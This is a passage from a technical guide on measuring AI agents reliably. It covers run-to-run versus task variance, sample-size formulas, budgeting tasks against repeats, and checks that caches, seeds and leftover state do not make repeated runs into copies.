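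Zhou and colleagues had 16 models write Python solutions to 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode, five times under each of two prompts. They left two models out of the summary figures because their settings were inconsistent. For the other 14, the ICC under the more detailed prompt ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74, and about 80% of problems came out the same way in all five runs. With so few problems in between, repetition had little to average. Unlimited runs reduce the variance of a score by at most the factor

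1 + *m*/Var(*p*),

which had a median of 1.34 and a maximum of 1.71. The width of an interval goes with the square root, so repetition could narrow it by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Model A would be near the upper end: its standard error would fall from 3.5 to 2.8 points, or by 20%.

The ICC can also be used to calculate the error from pooling all the runs as if each were a separate task, which is a common mistake. Pooling five runs of each of 99 problems gives 495 apparent observations. Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting interval was about half the correct width for a claim about new problems and about twice the correct width for a claim about those 99.

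Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about repetition. He compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question across many benchmarks, and separated the noise in each difference into noise from the choice of questions and noise from variation in each model's answers to the same question. The variation in answers usually contributed more, so averaging repeated answers could make a comparison much more precise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the variation in answers.

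The contrast was stronger for models that had more in common. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) on SWE-bench Verified. The choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as the variation in answers did, so averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter. Wang instead averaged five successive checkpoints, and the gap between the two training runs rose from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. This is not quite the same as repeating one agent, because successive checkpoints are slightly different models, but it also suggests that averaging reduces the noise.

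Zhou and colleagues' 23% concerns the score of one model, while Wang's result concerns the difference between two models on the same questions. Model A's figures show how both can be true:

| Quantity | Variance from the choice of tasks | Variance from one run per arm | How much unlimited runs narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 0.16 | 0.09 | 20% |
| Difference, separate tasks for each arm | 0.32 | 0.18 | 20% |
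| Difference, same tasks in both arms | 0.016 | 0.18 | 71% |

(The variances are per task, before division by *N*.)

Pairing by task removes the variance caused by difficulty that the arms share. If their chances of success have a correlation of 0.95 across tasks, pairing removes 95% of the 0.32 between-task variance. The run-to-run variance stays at 0.18, so most of what remains is noise that repeated runs can average out.

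Zhou and colleagues' data fit this account. Their interval for GPT-4.1's score extends about 9 points to either side, yet they estimate that with the same 99 problems they could detect a difference of about 5 points between their two prompts when each model serves as its own baseline.

Temperature also explains some of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues sampled at 0.3, where a model's answers vary less between runs. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that most of the noise came from the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from variation between answers to the same question at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature thus replaces noise that more runs could reduce with noise that only more tasks can reduce. Neither study is about long agent runs. Zhou and colleagues restrict their conclusions to programs written in a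 single turn, and Wang's leaderboard data for SWE-bench have only one run per task, which is too few to separate the two kinds of noise.

### Counting runs when the tasks are fixed

Bjarnason and colleagues turned the scatter between their rounds on SWE-bench Verified into a table of how many rounds each arm needs. If σ is the standard deviation of a single round's score and Δ the improvement to detect, the number for 80% power at the 5% level is

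*n* = 2 × (2.8 σ/Δ)²

| Improvement | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The three columns show the smallest, median and largest standard deviations observed. Halving the improvement to be detected quadruples the number of rounds needed, so a 2-point improvement takes nine rounds and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

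All of those rounds used the same 500 tasks, so σ measures only run-to-run noise. Nine rounds are enough to show that one agent is 2 points better on SWE-bench Verified, but they may be too few to show that it is better at repairing software in general. If the effect varied across those 500 tasks as much as the memory tool's effect varies across its 200, it would take about 24 rounds to show a 2-point advantage on tasks of that kind in general, and no number of rounds on these 500 tasks would be enough to show a 1-point advantage.

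To detect a gain of 3 points on its own 200 tasks, the constructed team needs about eight runs per task in each arm. To detect the same gain on coding tasks like these in general, it needs about 26. A gain of 2 points takes 18 runs to detect on the fixed tasks. The team cannot detect a gain that small for coding tasks in general, because even with unlimited runs of its 200 tasks, the smallest detectable gain is 2.5 points.

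The smallest entries in the table may be unreliable because the formula treats σ as known, and a team with one or two rounds per arm can't estimate σ from the spread of its round scores. Results for individual tasks are far more informative. Wang simulated 100 questions with five answers each and estimated the run-to-run variance both from the spread of the five overall scores and from the disagreement among the five answers to each question. The estimate based on overall scores was about 500 times more variable. A team that has kept the result of every run can therefore estimate its run-to-run noise quite well after two or three rounds.

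### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

The team's 2,000 runs on model A could cover more tasks with fewer repeats, or the reverse:

| Tasks | Runs per task in each arm | Standard error | Detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.2 | 6.3 |

If tasks cost nothing, one run on each of 1,000 tasks is the best design. The advantage over 200 tasks is only 0.6 points, though, and somebody has to write the other 800 tasks and check their hidden tests. Zhou and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. If a new task costs *c*ₜ and a run costs *c*ᵣ, the number of repeats that gives the most precise score for the money is

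*R** = √( *m* *c*ₜ / (Var(*p*) *c*ᵣ) )

On one paper's benchmark, running each problem more than once became worthwhile when adding a new problem took more resources than about 3.5 runs. Five runs per problem were the best choice only when adding a problem took about as many resources as 88 runs.

This formula is for a single score. In a paired comparison, Var(*d*) takes the place of Var(*p*), the noise of both arms enters, and each repeat costs two runs:

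*R** = √( (*m*₁ + *m*₀) *c*ₜ / (2 Var(*d*) *c*ᵣ) )

With the memory tool's figures, five runs per arm is the best choice once adding a task takes as many resources as 4.4 runs. A coding task with verified hidden tests will often take more than that, so the team's five rounds look low. The exact number matters little, because precision changes slowly near the best number. Zhou and colleagues calculate that five runs would give an interval only 1.3% wider than the best design if each problem took ten times the assumed resources, and 9% wider if it took a tenth.

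Repeating evaluations helps much less when the effect varies a lot. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tests whether models can improve their own scaffolds, using scores from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. Its unit of replication is the lineage, which is one scaffold with its successive revisions. Across 27 lineages, the change in score had a standard deviation of 11.9 points, so the study could detect an average change of about 6.4 points. Unlimited repeat evaluations would have lowered this only to 5.9. Evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000. Using 126 lineages would cost about $85,000 and, by the same formula, reduce the detectable change to about 3 points.

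Models behave like lineages in this respect: the team has three of them, and further runs or tasks only measure those three more exactly. (A later section takes up how many models a general claim needs.)

### Pilots

The team needs *m* and Var(*d*) before it can use any of these formulas. If it has no data of its own, it can use an approximation that Wang found holds on most benchmarks. With one run per task, the variance of a paired difference per task is close to *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the average score. For model A, this gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.196, and a detectable gain of 9.9 points instead of 8.8. The approximation is close enough to show that a single round would be insufficient.

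A pilot of two or three runs per task gives better figures. With two runs, *m* is half the share of tasks on which the runs disagree. If 36 of the 200 baseline tasks are solved in one run but not the other, *m* is 0.09. To find Var(*d*), the team computes the variance of the observed differences across tasks and subtracts the part due to run-to-run noise, (*m*₁ + *m*₀)/*R*. Without this subtraction, two runs per arm would give a variance of about 0.106, more than six times the true 0.016. Wang tested the correction on MATH500 with five answers per question and found that without it the estimate was typically wrong by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

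Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs for a pilot. Using that many runs on half of their problems, they predicted the ICC on the other half with an average error of about 0.1, not much worse than with all five runs. This result doesn't fully carry over to a paired comparison, where the quantity of interest, Var(*d*), is a small remainder. If model A has 74 uncertain tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, a two-run pilot on all 200 tasks estimates *m* to within about 0.01. But the standard error of Var(*d*) is about 0.02, larger than its true value of 0.016, so the estimate could easily be negative. A third run reduces the standard error to about 0.011. The team can use such a pilot to estimate how much noise repetition will remove, but it should plan with a range of values for Var(*d*). If Var(*d*) were 0.03, for example, the smallest gain detectable with unlimited runs would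 be 3.4 points instead of 2.5.

The team should not use the pilot's estimate of the effect to size the experiment. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares coding agents on open-weight models and calculates that confirming the largest gap it observed would take about 20 runs of each, and confirming the largest gap between two agents on the same model would take about 66. It warns that both gaps are inflated because they were picked after the results were in. Like Jarmak, it recommends starting from the smallest difference that matters for the decision, which the team has already set at 3 points. Stopping at a pilot can also favor the wrong agent. In the same data, with three runs each, the weaker of two agents on the same model came out ahead in 28 to 44% of all possible draws.

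### Running only some of the tasks

A team can also save money by leaving tasks out. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed completed results from public benchmarks to find how many tasks would have given the same verdict on a pair of agents as the full set. Huang allowed at most 5% wrong verdicts in each direction and at most 25% undecided comparisons. Huang also required the selected tasks to represent every group, such as the issues from one repository, roughly in proportion to its size, since an agent that leads on one repository may trail on the rest.

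When the question was only which agent scored higher, 15% of the tasks were enough on AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps through code, and 25% were enough on tau-bench, where they serve simulated customers. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. The smaller SWE-bench Lite did not meet the targets even at 95%, because too many comparisons remained undecided. A safe fraction for one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the safe fraction for another. Success here also means only agreeing with the full benchmark, and when two agents are one task apart, their order on the full benchmark may be due to luck.

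*DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) chooses a subset of benchmark tasks so that developers can test each change to a coding agent without paying for a whole benchmark. It uses published results on DeepSWE, which has 113 long coding tasks and four runs for nearly every combination of task and configuration (a model at a given reasoning effort). For each task, the program draws one of the four runs per configuration and correlates the results with the configurations' scores on the full benchmark. It repeats the draw 10,000 times and ranks the tasks by the fifth percentile of the correlation, so a task ranks high only if a single run of it is nearly always informative about the full score. Only 22 of the 113 tasks had a fifth percentile of at least 0.50. The program then goes down the ranking and takes each task that still fits the budget.

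It also replaces pass or fail with the fraction of the new tests the agent's code passes, and converts that fraction to the scale of the full benchmark. This keeps information that a pass-or-fail score discards. Under pass-or-fail scoring, only 11 tasks would have reached 0.50.

Conn projects that nine tasks with one run each, at a cost of $113.08, could distinguish two configurations that lie 20.3 points apart on the full benchmark. The published runs of those two configurations cost $3,063.63. Much of the saving comes from running each task only once, since one run on each of 109 tasks would have cost $740.58. The projection is also optimistic, because Conn added tasks until the expected result just reached significance (*p* = 0.047), and a design whose expected result is at the threshold misses the effect about half the time. He used the same data to choose the tasks and to project their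 performance, and has not compared his selection with a random one of equal cost.

Conn used eight tasks to revise a set of instructions for a coding agent, with 13 evaluations that cost $27.86. The final version was 58% cheaper to run than the initial one and cheaper on all eight tasks, which is convincing evidence of a saving. Its score was 5.9 points higher, but the standard error was also 5.9 points, so the design could reliably detect only score differences of about 16.5 points or more. That standard error covers only run-to-run noise, and Conn had to borrow it from published runs with a different scaffold.

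A small subset of tasks may leave out the ones where the memory tool helps. DeltaSelect favours tasks that track general ability, and these may not be the tasks where an agent benefits from notes. A random subset can miss those tasks too. If the whole gain comes from 18 of the 200 tasks, a random subset of 20 will contain none of those 18 about one time in seven, and the team would then conclude that the tool does nothing, however many runs it did.

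## Checking caches and seeds so that repeated runs are separate

The sample-size calculations treat the five rounds in each arm as five separate attempts at every task, but they may not be separate. Evaluation software saves time in several places by reusing earlier results, and a fixed seed can make a new run repeat an old one. Copied runs add no information about the agent, but they make its results look more consistent than they are, which inflates significance. The team in the constructed example therefore has to check that its 6,000 runs are separate before analysing them.

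### What a cache key must contain

A *cache* stores each result under a *key*, which describes the request that produced it. If a later request has the same key, the cache returns the stored result (a *hit*). Otherwise the software runs the request (a *miss*). The key must contain everything that could change the result. If the result is partly random, the key must also contain the round, or the second round will receive the first round's result.

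An agent comparison can involve four such stores:

| Store | What a hit replaces | What the key must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Model replies | One reply from the model | Exact model version and server, all earlier messages, sampling settings, available tools, experiment and round |
| Finished runs | A whole run | Task, arm, version of the agent's code, model version, settings, round |
| Tool and web results | The result of one tool call | Tool version, full arguments, contents of the files the tool reads, date of the web page |
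| Scores | One grading | The full answer, the version of the tests or grading instructions, and the judge model's version if a model does the grading |

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, has an optional cache for model replies. According to Inspect's documentation page *Caching*, the cache key consists of the model's name and server address, the message history, the generation settings, the available tools and the number of the round, which Inspect calls an *epoch*. Stored replies expire after a week by default.

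The epoch number separates rounds only if one command starts them all, because the key contains nothing that identifies the command. If the team starts the same one-round command five times within a week, every round has epoch number 1, and rounds 2 to 5 receive the replies from round 1. A user can also remove the epoch number from the key with one setting. To keep the cache for recovering from crashes, the team can add a different label to the key for each arm and round. Inspect calls these labels scopes.

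A cache may be on even if nobody on the team chose to use it for this project. Inspect reads settings from a .env file in the current folder or a folder above it, and UK AISI's *Options* explains that such a file can set any command-line option. A colleague who turned on the cache for another project could therefore have turned it on for this one too.

In an agent run, a reply cache of this kind can copy the early steps from a previous run while the later steps are newly generated. The first request of round 2 matches that of round 1, so the agent receives the same reply and makes the same tool call. If the tool returns the same text, the second request matches too. The copying ends when a tool result differs, perhaps because it contains the time of day or the name of a temporary folder. The two runs can then end differently even though their first ten steps are the same.

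lmms-eval, a framework for testing models that handle images as well as text, reduces the risk by storing only replies that it considers deterministic. lmms-eval's *Response Cache* lists the conditions: a request with a temperature above 0, for example, always goes to the model. At temperature 0, however, the repeats return the stored reply and the experimenter measures no run-to-run noise at all. Bjarnason and colleagues found as much noise at temperature 0 as at the usual temperature, so this zero would come from the cache and not from the model.

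An older cache in lmms-eval keeps a separate folder for each model and identifies the replies in it only by task name and item number. Because it ignores temperature, five repeats of an item can all return the same stored reply. It also ignores the prompt, so if someone used it to compare two prompts on one model, the run with the second prompt would return the answers to the first, and the change would appear to have no effect.

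### Stored runs, tool results and scores

Many evaluation programs can resume an interrupted experiment by skipping runs that already have a result. This is safe if the stored result came from the same agent. If the team fixes a bug in the memory tool halfway through and then resumes, the treatment arm will mix runs from two versions of the tool. Resuming can also introduce retries that the plan didn't allow. For example, lmms-eval's newer cache doesn't store empty replies, so a repeated evaluation keeps the usable replies and queries the model again for the empty ones.

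The scoring program for SWE-bench doesn't distinguish repeated runs that share a run identifier. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, it stores results by run identifier and task. If a user submits a different patch (an agent's set of code changes) for the same task under the same identifier, the program returns the first patch's result without testing the second.

A team that scored all five rounds under one identifier would get five identical columns of scores for five different sets of patches. If it used that identifier for both arms, the treatment arm would also get the baseline's scores. The log folders are also divided by model name, but this doesn't separate the arms because both use the same model. The team in the constructed example would need a separate identifier for each combination of model, arm and round, 30 in all.

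This mistake is easy to make with *sb-cli*, the cloud version of SWE-bench's evaluation program. If the user gives no run identifier, it uses the name of the folder that holds the patches, and by default it doesn't overwrite an existing report. The local program saves the patch it applied next to each result, so the team can compare that file with the patch in the run's transcript and, if they differ, conclude that the score belongs to another run.

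A tool cache can mislead the agent by returning outdated results. Suppose a test runner caches its results using only the command as the key. The agent runs the tests, sees a failure, fixes the code and runs the same command again. It then gets the old failure from the cache and may undo a correct fix. To prevent this, the key must also reflect the contents of the files, for example by including a *hash*, a short code computed from text that is always the same for identical text and almost certainly changes when the text does.

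The team may want to cache web pages, because a fixed snapshot gives both arms the same pages. The snapshot has to include every page that either arm requests. If the team recorded it during baseline runs, an agent with the memory tool may request pages that the snapshot lacks, and those requests will fail or return newer pages only in the treatment arm.

When a model acts as judge, its cache key needs to include the complete answer. If the key contains only the task name, every later answer to that task gets the first answer's grade. Reusing the agent's answers while changing the judge is legitimate. UK AISI recommends caching for this purpose, because a developer revising the scoring program wants to grade the same answers each time.

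### Caches that do not copy answers

Model providers run a similarly named *prompt cache*, but it does not make runs copies of each other, because the model still generates a fresh reply to each request. A model has to process all the preceding text before it can write its next token, and each request in an agent run repeats the whole conversation so far and adds a little at the end. The provider keeps the intermediate calculations for the repeated beginning and processes only the new part.

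Inspect counts tokens written to and read from the provider's prompt cache separately from ordinary input and output. In an example from UK AISI, the total of 13,684 tokens includes 22 ordinary input tokens, 1,711 written to the cache, 11,442 read from it, and 509 output tokens. The model generated the output for this request, even though most of the input came from the cache. Anthropic charges about 25% more than the ordinary input price for writing to the cache and 90% less for reading from it. At those prices, the input costs about a quarter of what it would without the cache.

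The hypothetical team can therefore leave prompt caching on in both arms. If it also compares costs or running times, it should make sure that one arm doesn't regularly start with a full cache and the other with an empty one. OpenAI keeps cache entries for at least 30 minutes on its newer models, so the team may pay full price again for a run that starts after a long pause.

Container images are another harmless case. SWE-bench's scoring program keeps images of installed software so that it doesn't have to build them each time, and SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* offers four levels of this. Reusing an image saves installation time without reusing a score. (Files and services that an earlier run leaves behind are a separate problem.)

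### When only one arm hits the cache

Even a good cache key can spoil a paired comparison, because the key usually includes the change under test. The memory tool adds an entry to the list of tools and a description to the prompt, so every treatment request misses the cache. The baseline's requests are the same as last week's, so the cache returns last week's replies.

Suppose the memory tool has no effect. The team runs the baseline on Monday during setup, then starts both arms on Thursday with the cache still on. The provider updates the model in between. Many model names are aliases. UK AISI gives the example of gpt-5.5, which may point to a different version over time. The model name in the cache key stays the same, so the baseline arm keeps receiving the old version's cached replies, while the treatment arm gets replies from the new version. If the new version solves 53% of the tasks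 and the old one 50%, the memory tool appears to add 3 points, which is the smallest gain the team cares about.

Several of the usual precautions don't prevent or reveal this failure. Interleaving the arms on Thursday doesn't help, because the baseline replies date from Monday. Comparing rounds within the baseline arm doesn't reveal the problem, because Monday's five rounds were run separately and differ as much as they should. Repeating the comparison the next day would show the gain again.

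Caching also affects running times. A stored reply arrives almost at once, so the baseline agent rarely reaches its time limit or runs into an outage, while the treatment agent waits for the model at every step. This would make the tool look worse than it is. The two errors may partly cancel, but the team can't tell by how much.

The simplest remedy is to turn off the reply cache in both arms for the final experiment, or to start with an empty cache folder. The team should also specify an exact model version, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. Changing the version then changes the cache key, which triggers a new call to the model.

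### Seeds that do not separate runs

Papers often describe repeated runs as "five seeds". The number of seeds matters only if the seed reaches the random-number generator that affects the outcome and has a different value in each round.

Sometimes the provider ignores the seed. Inspect's seed option works for OpenAI, Google, Groq, Mistral, HuggingFace and vLLM, a program for serving models on one's own machines. UK AISI's list doesn't include Anthropic, so "seeds 1 to 5" for a Claude model would label the runs without affecting sampling. The five runs can still be good replicates because the provider draws new random numbers each time, but setting the seed to 3 won't reproduce run 3.

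OpenAI marks the seed setting in its Chat Completions interface as deprecated and promises only a best effort to make replies repeatable. Each reply includes a fingerprint of the serving system, which shows when the system has changed. Microsoft warns that replies from its hosted version can vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same, and that longer replies generally vary more. The setting may be disappearing for agents. According to OpenAI's change log, its GPT-6.2 models call tools only through the newer Responses interface, and the user who started the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* could not find a seed setting in that interface.

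An experimenter's log may also be misleading. Zhou and colleagues, whose experiment on LeetCode problems measured the gain from repetition, found that their logs recorded the settings they had configured rather than the ones they had sent. The logs listed a top-p value (a limit on which tokens the sampler may choose) for the Claude models, although the requests contained only a temperature. They had to reconstruct the true settings from the code in use on each date. A logged seed is therefore weak evidence that the model received it.

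A default seed causes the opposite problem, because runs that should differ may repeat. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the current engine, V1, uses seed 0 unless the user chooses another, and doesn't allow the seed to be left unset. This default keeps results consistent across restarts, even at a temperature above 0. The previous engine, V0, had no default seed, according to an example script from vLLM. A team that restarts its server before every round could therefore run the same commands and get five different rounds before upgrading from V0 to V1, but five similar ones afterward.

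It is hard to predict how similar the runs would be. vLLM guarantees exact repetition only under special settings, and only on the same hardware and version. Without those settings, rounding differences will eventually change a token and the runs will diverge from there, so they would share only their openings. Rounds within one server session are less of a concern, because the random number generator continues from where it stopped.

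One of vLLM's settings for repeatable output runs the model in the same process as the user's code, so vLLM's seed also resets the random number generator that the user's code draws from. If the team shuffles its tasks or randomly chooses the order of the arms after loading the model, it will get the same task order and arm order in every round.

A seed can also control something other than sampling. Inspect has separate options for the sampling seed, task shuffling and the number of epochs. Changing only the shuffle across five runs gives five task orders, but whether it also gives five separate sets of replies depends on whether the sampler draws new random numbers for each run or starts again from 0.

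Finally, the developer may have already used the same seeds for tuning. Suppose the team tries ten equally good wordings of the memory tool's instructions, one round each. With a standard deviation of 2.15 points per round, the best of the ten will score about 3.3 points above the average by luck. If the team then tests that wording on the same seeds, and the seeds control the outcomes, the lucky advantage will recur and look like a gain. This is a risk with stored replies and with simulated events, such as the fault schedules in Sakib's back office. The final experiment needs seeds that the team did not use for tuning.

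### A frozen draw

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much noise is removed when repeated runs share their random starting material. It used the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote two programs per puzzle. One arm submitted these programs directly, while the other first ran an evolutionary search that altered and recombined them without calling the model again.

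Both arms read the model's programs from one store. This is a sound use of a cache, because it compares the two arms on the same samples from the model. But repeating the search on the same stored programs doesn't show how the result would change if the model wrote new ones.

Four repetitions of the search on one stored draw had a standard deviation of 0.19 solved tasks. When Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had the model write new programs, three independent draws had a standard deviation of 2.24, so the error bar from the stored draw was about twelve times too small. Three draws give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation (the 95% interval is about 1.2 to 14), but even 1.2 is above 0.7, the upper end of the interval for the stored draw.

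The search solved 10.0 more tasks than direct submission on the first draw, 6.5 more on the second and 11.2 more on the third. An experimenter with only the second draw could have reported a gain of 6.5 with an error of about 0.2, and one with only the third could have reported a gain of 11.2 with a similar error. Both experimenters would have been badly overconfident. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report the average over the draws, 9.2, with a standard error of 1.4.

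Results can still vary when the search seed is fixed. In another test, they let the search ask the model for further suggestions and ran it eight times with the same search seed and stored programs. Scores ranged from 63.3 to 68.3, with a standard deviation of 1.86, and 23 of the 120 tasks had different results between runs. The variation came from the provider's new replies. This spread leaves out the variation between initial draws, so the runs were not fully independent, although an experimenter who saw it might well conclude that they were.

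For the constructed team, the arms may share a random draw within a round, but each round needs its own draw. If the team stores anything random, such as plans that the agent wrote in advance, it needs five separate stored sets for five rounds.

### Looking for copies in the records

The easiest test is to hash the transcripts. The team first removes the parts that always differ, such as run identifiers and timestamps, because they would give a copied transcript a new hash. It then looks for matching hashes among the five rounds of each task, between the two arms, and between this experiment and earlier ones.

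It should also hash each model reply separately to find runs that share only an opening. Short replies will sometimes match without copying, because two agents may both begin by listing the files in the current folder. But Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the transcript, so at an ordinary temperature, several identical long replies in a row are strong evidence of copying.

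At temperature 0, identical text is weaker evidence of a cache, because a model may write the same text again without one. For the standard error, five identical runs of a task provide only as much information as one run, whether a cache copied the text or a deterministic model generated it five times.

To find out which of these happened, the team needs details of the individual requests:

| Record | Fresh reply | Stored reply |
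|---|---|---|
| Identifier from the provider | New for each reply | Repeats an earlier one, or is missing |
| Time of creation | Falls within the run | Falls before the run began |
| Waiting time | Grows with the length of the reply | Almost none, even for a long reply |
| Output tokens | Appear in the log and on the provider's bill | May appear in the log, but not on the bill |

Comparing the logs with the bill helps because a cache may store the token counts with a reply and log them again when it reuses the reply. If the logs for five rounds add up to five million output tokens and the provider charged for one million, four of the rounds were probably copies. Reads from the prompt cache are not suspicious as long as the provider also counts new output tokens. They shorten the wait before a reply begins, so the team should judge waiting time by long replies, which take time to generate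 even when the prompt is cached.

You can also use these records to detect the one-sided failure, which a search for duplicates within the experiment would miss. If the experiment began on Thursday but the baseline replies date from Monday, those replies came from an earlier run. A fingerprint or model version that differs between the arms is another sign.

### Same-seed and different-seed pairs

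Next, the team can test what its seed setting does. It picks perhaps 20 tasks, switches off the reply cache, and runs each task twice with the same seed and twice with different seeds. If the team will restart the server between rounds of the real experiment, it has to restart the server between these runs too. It then compares where the transcripts in each pair first differ, which is much more sensitive than comparing scores.

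| Runs with the same seed | Runs with different seeds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, or diverge late | Diverge early | The seed controls sampling |
| Diverge early | Diverge early | The seed has little effect, and the runs are separate anyway |
| Identical | Identical | A cache is still on, the model is deterministic, or a default seed has replaced the team's own |

The cache has to be off because two requests with the same seed may also share a cache key. The second request could then return a copy of the first reply, and the match could be mistaken for evidence that the seed controls the sampler.

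Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues used an exact rerun this way before trusting the differences between their three draws. They repeated the first draw with its original stored programs, and the rerun matched the original result on all 120 tasks in each of three repetitions, averaging 59.33 solved tasks per repetition. This showed that their code had not changed between runs, so the variation between draws came from the draws themselves.

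### How often two runs should disagree

Scores are less informative than transcripts, but published datasets often contain nothing else. If *pᵢ* is the agent's chance of solving task *i*, two independent runs disagree on that task with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Over *N* tasks, the expected number of disagreements is

*D* = 2*N* × *m*,

where *m* is again the average of *p*(1 − *p*). For model A, *m* is 0.09, so two rounds in the same arm should disagree on about 36 of the 200 tasks. The actual number will vary with a standard deviation of about 4. If model A's uncertain tasks are 74 coin tosses, the chance of no disagreement at all is less than one in 10²². Zero would mean that the rounds are copies or repeat the same random numbers.

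Partial copying reduces the number of disagreements in proportion. If half the runs in round 2 were copied from round 1, the two rounds will disagree on about 18 tasks, which is also far too few. The team should count the disagreements in all ten pairs of the five rounds. If rounds 1 and 2 disagree on 2 tasks and every other pair disagrees on 30 to 40, something went wrong with one of those two rounds.

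The expected value has to come from runs the team knows are separate, such as a pilot with distinct transcripts. Estimating *m* from the suspect runs would be circular, because copied runs give an *m* of 0, which predicts no disagreement.

The expected rate of disagreement also has to come from the same agent and benchmark. The estimates of *m* by Zhou and colleagues imply that two runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash would disagree on about 17 of their 99 problems, but two runs of Qwen-Turbo on only about 2. For Qwen-Turbo, between 5% and 11% of pairs of truly separate runs would show no disagreement. Very capable agents can be just as consistent, as GPT-6 Astra was on OSWorld.

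Equal total scores are even weaker evidence. In the constructed results for model A, rounds 3 and 5 of the treatment arm both scored 56.0%. Two independent rounds of this agent tie exactly about one time in 15, so the ten pairs of rounds in an arm are about as likely to include a tie as not. Round 2 scored 51.5% in both arms, and round 4 scored 52.5% in both. These ties look more worrying because a score store shared by the arms would also produce them. If the team compares the two second rounds task by task and finds 38 disagreements, 19 in each direction, then the tie in round 2 is a coincidence, because the team expects about 40 disagreements between the arms.

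Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that they are separate, either, because a noisy scoring program can give two results for the same answer. At the rate Liu and colleagues found when they rescored frozen programs, two copied rounds of 200 tasks would still differ on about 12. Zhou and colleagues mention the same possibility for LeetCode, where 7.3% of the runs exceeded the time limit and identical code may finish in time on one run but not on another. Comparing the submitted answers rather than their scores avoids this problem.

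### Checks that use run numbers

Zhou and colleagues checked for dependence among their five runs per problem in two further ways, which need only the scores and run numbers. They first asked whether the pass rate depended on the run number. The highest and lowest of the five rates differed by only 0.8 points under the detailed prompt and 1.4 points under the minimal prompt. Cochran's Q, which compares success rates across repeated attempts at the same problems, gave p-values of 0.90 and 0.56, so the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

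In the second check, Zhou and colleagues tested whether neighbouring runs, such as 2 and 3, agreed more often than runs further apart, using only problems with mixed outcomes. Neighbours agreed 49.7% of the time and other pairs 51.9%. If one run had influenced the next, neighbours should have agreed more often than other pairs. The small difference is in the opposite direction and could easily be chance (p = 0.09).

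The second check can detect some copying. If round 2 copied round 1 throughout and the uncertain tasks were coin tosses, neighbouring runs would agree on about 57% of the mixed tasks and other pairs on about 43%. But if all five rounds were copies of one another, neither check would detect it, because the five pass rates would be exactly equal and no task would have mixed outcomes for the second check to use.

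Zhou and colleagues point out this limitation, and note that only Qwen-Turbo comes close to the intraclass correlation of 1 that such copying would produce. The checks also can't detect a gradual change in the service, because all the requests for a model and prompt went into one batch job and the run numbers don't show the order in which the provider processed them. Zhou and colleagues recommend recording the time of each request or deliberately interleaving the requests, which they had not done. The constructed team has done both, so it can look directly for changes over time.

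If the team finds copied runs, it should keep the original of each and repeat the rest. Leaving the copies out would give some tasks five runs and others one or two, and the affected tasks may not be a random selection. The team also has to repeat each run's partner in the other arm, as with any rerun. When the copies come from a score store, the transcripts are still valid, and the team only has to score them again under new identifiers.

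## Starting each run from clean state, and re-running a result

An earlier run can affect a later one through what it leaves behind, even if the two have separate model replies and separate scores. For example, the memory tool might keep its notes folder between rounds. A run starts from a *clean state* only if the team has verified that nothing from an earlier run remains. Emptying the working folder is seldom enough, because agents also install software, start programs and change records in outside services.

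### What an agent leaves behind

| Left behind | Effect on a later run | How it can favour one arm |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent finds an old patch or test log | If the baseline always goes first, only the treatment agent inherits them |
| Installed packages | The agent saves the time needed to install them | The arm that more often runs out of time gains more |
| Running processes | An old server blocks the port that a new one needs | If only the memory tool starts a server, the run after each treatment run suffers |
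| Database rows | Creating a user fails because the user already exists | The arm that goes second fails more often |
| Accounts | Earlier runs have used up a request quota | If each arm has its own account, the arm that makes more requests runs out sooner |
| Stored memory | The agent reads notes about the same task | Only the treatment agent can look them up |
| Delayed writes | A change arrives after the next run has begun | The arm that goes second starts from a state that then changes |

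The team tosses a coin to decide which arm runs first, which evens out effects that depend only on going second. It doesn't even out the effect of stored notes, because they help the treatment arm in either order. Leftover notes can also hide a real gain if the memory tool saves them as plain text in a folder that both arms can open, because the baseline agent may read them and catch up.

Agents can do much worse when they start from another agent's unsuccessful work. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started five models on the same coding tasks in two ways: from the original repository, and from a repository containing work that another agent had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. On tasks from DeepSWE, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower from the leftover work. GPT-6-Sol, for example, solved 65.6% of the tasks from a clean start and 33.5%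 from the leftover work. The models mostly accepted the work they inherited, and in 59 to 88% of the failed attempts, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start.

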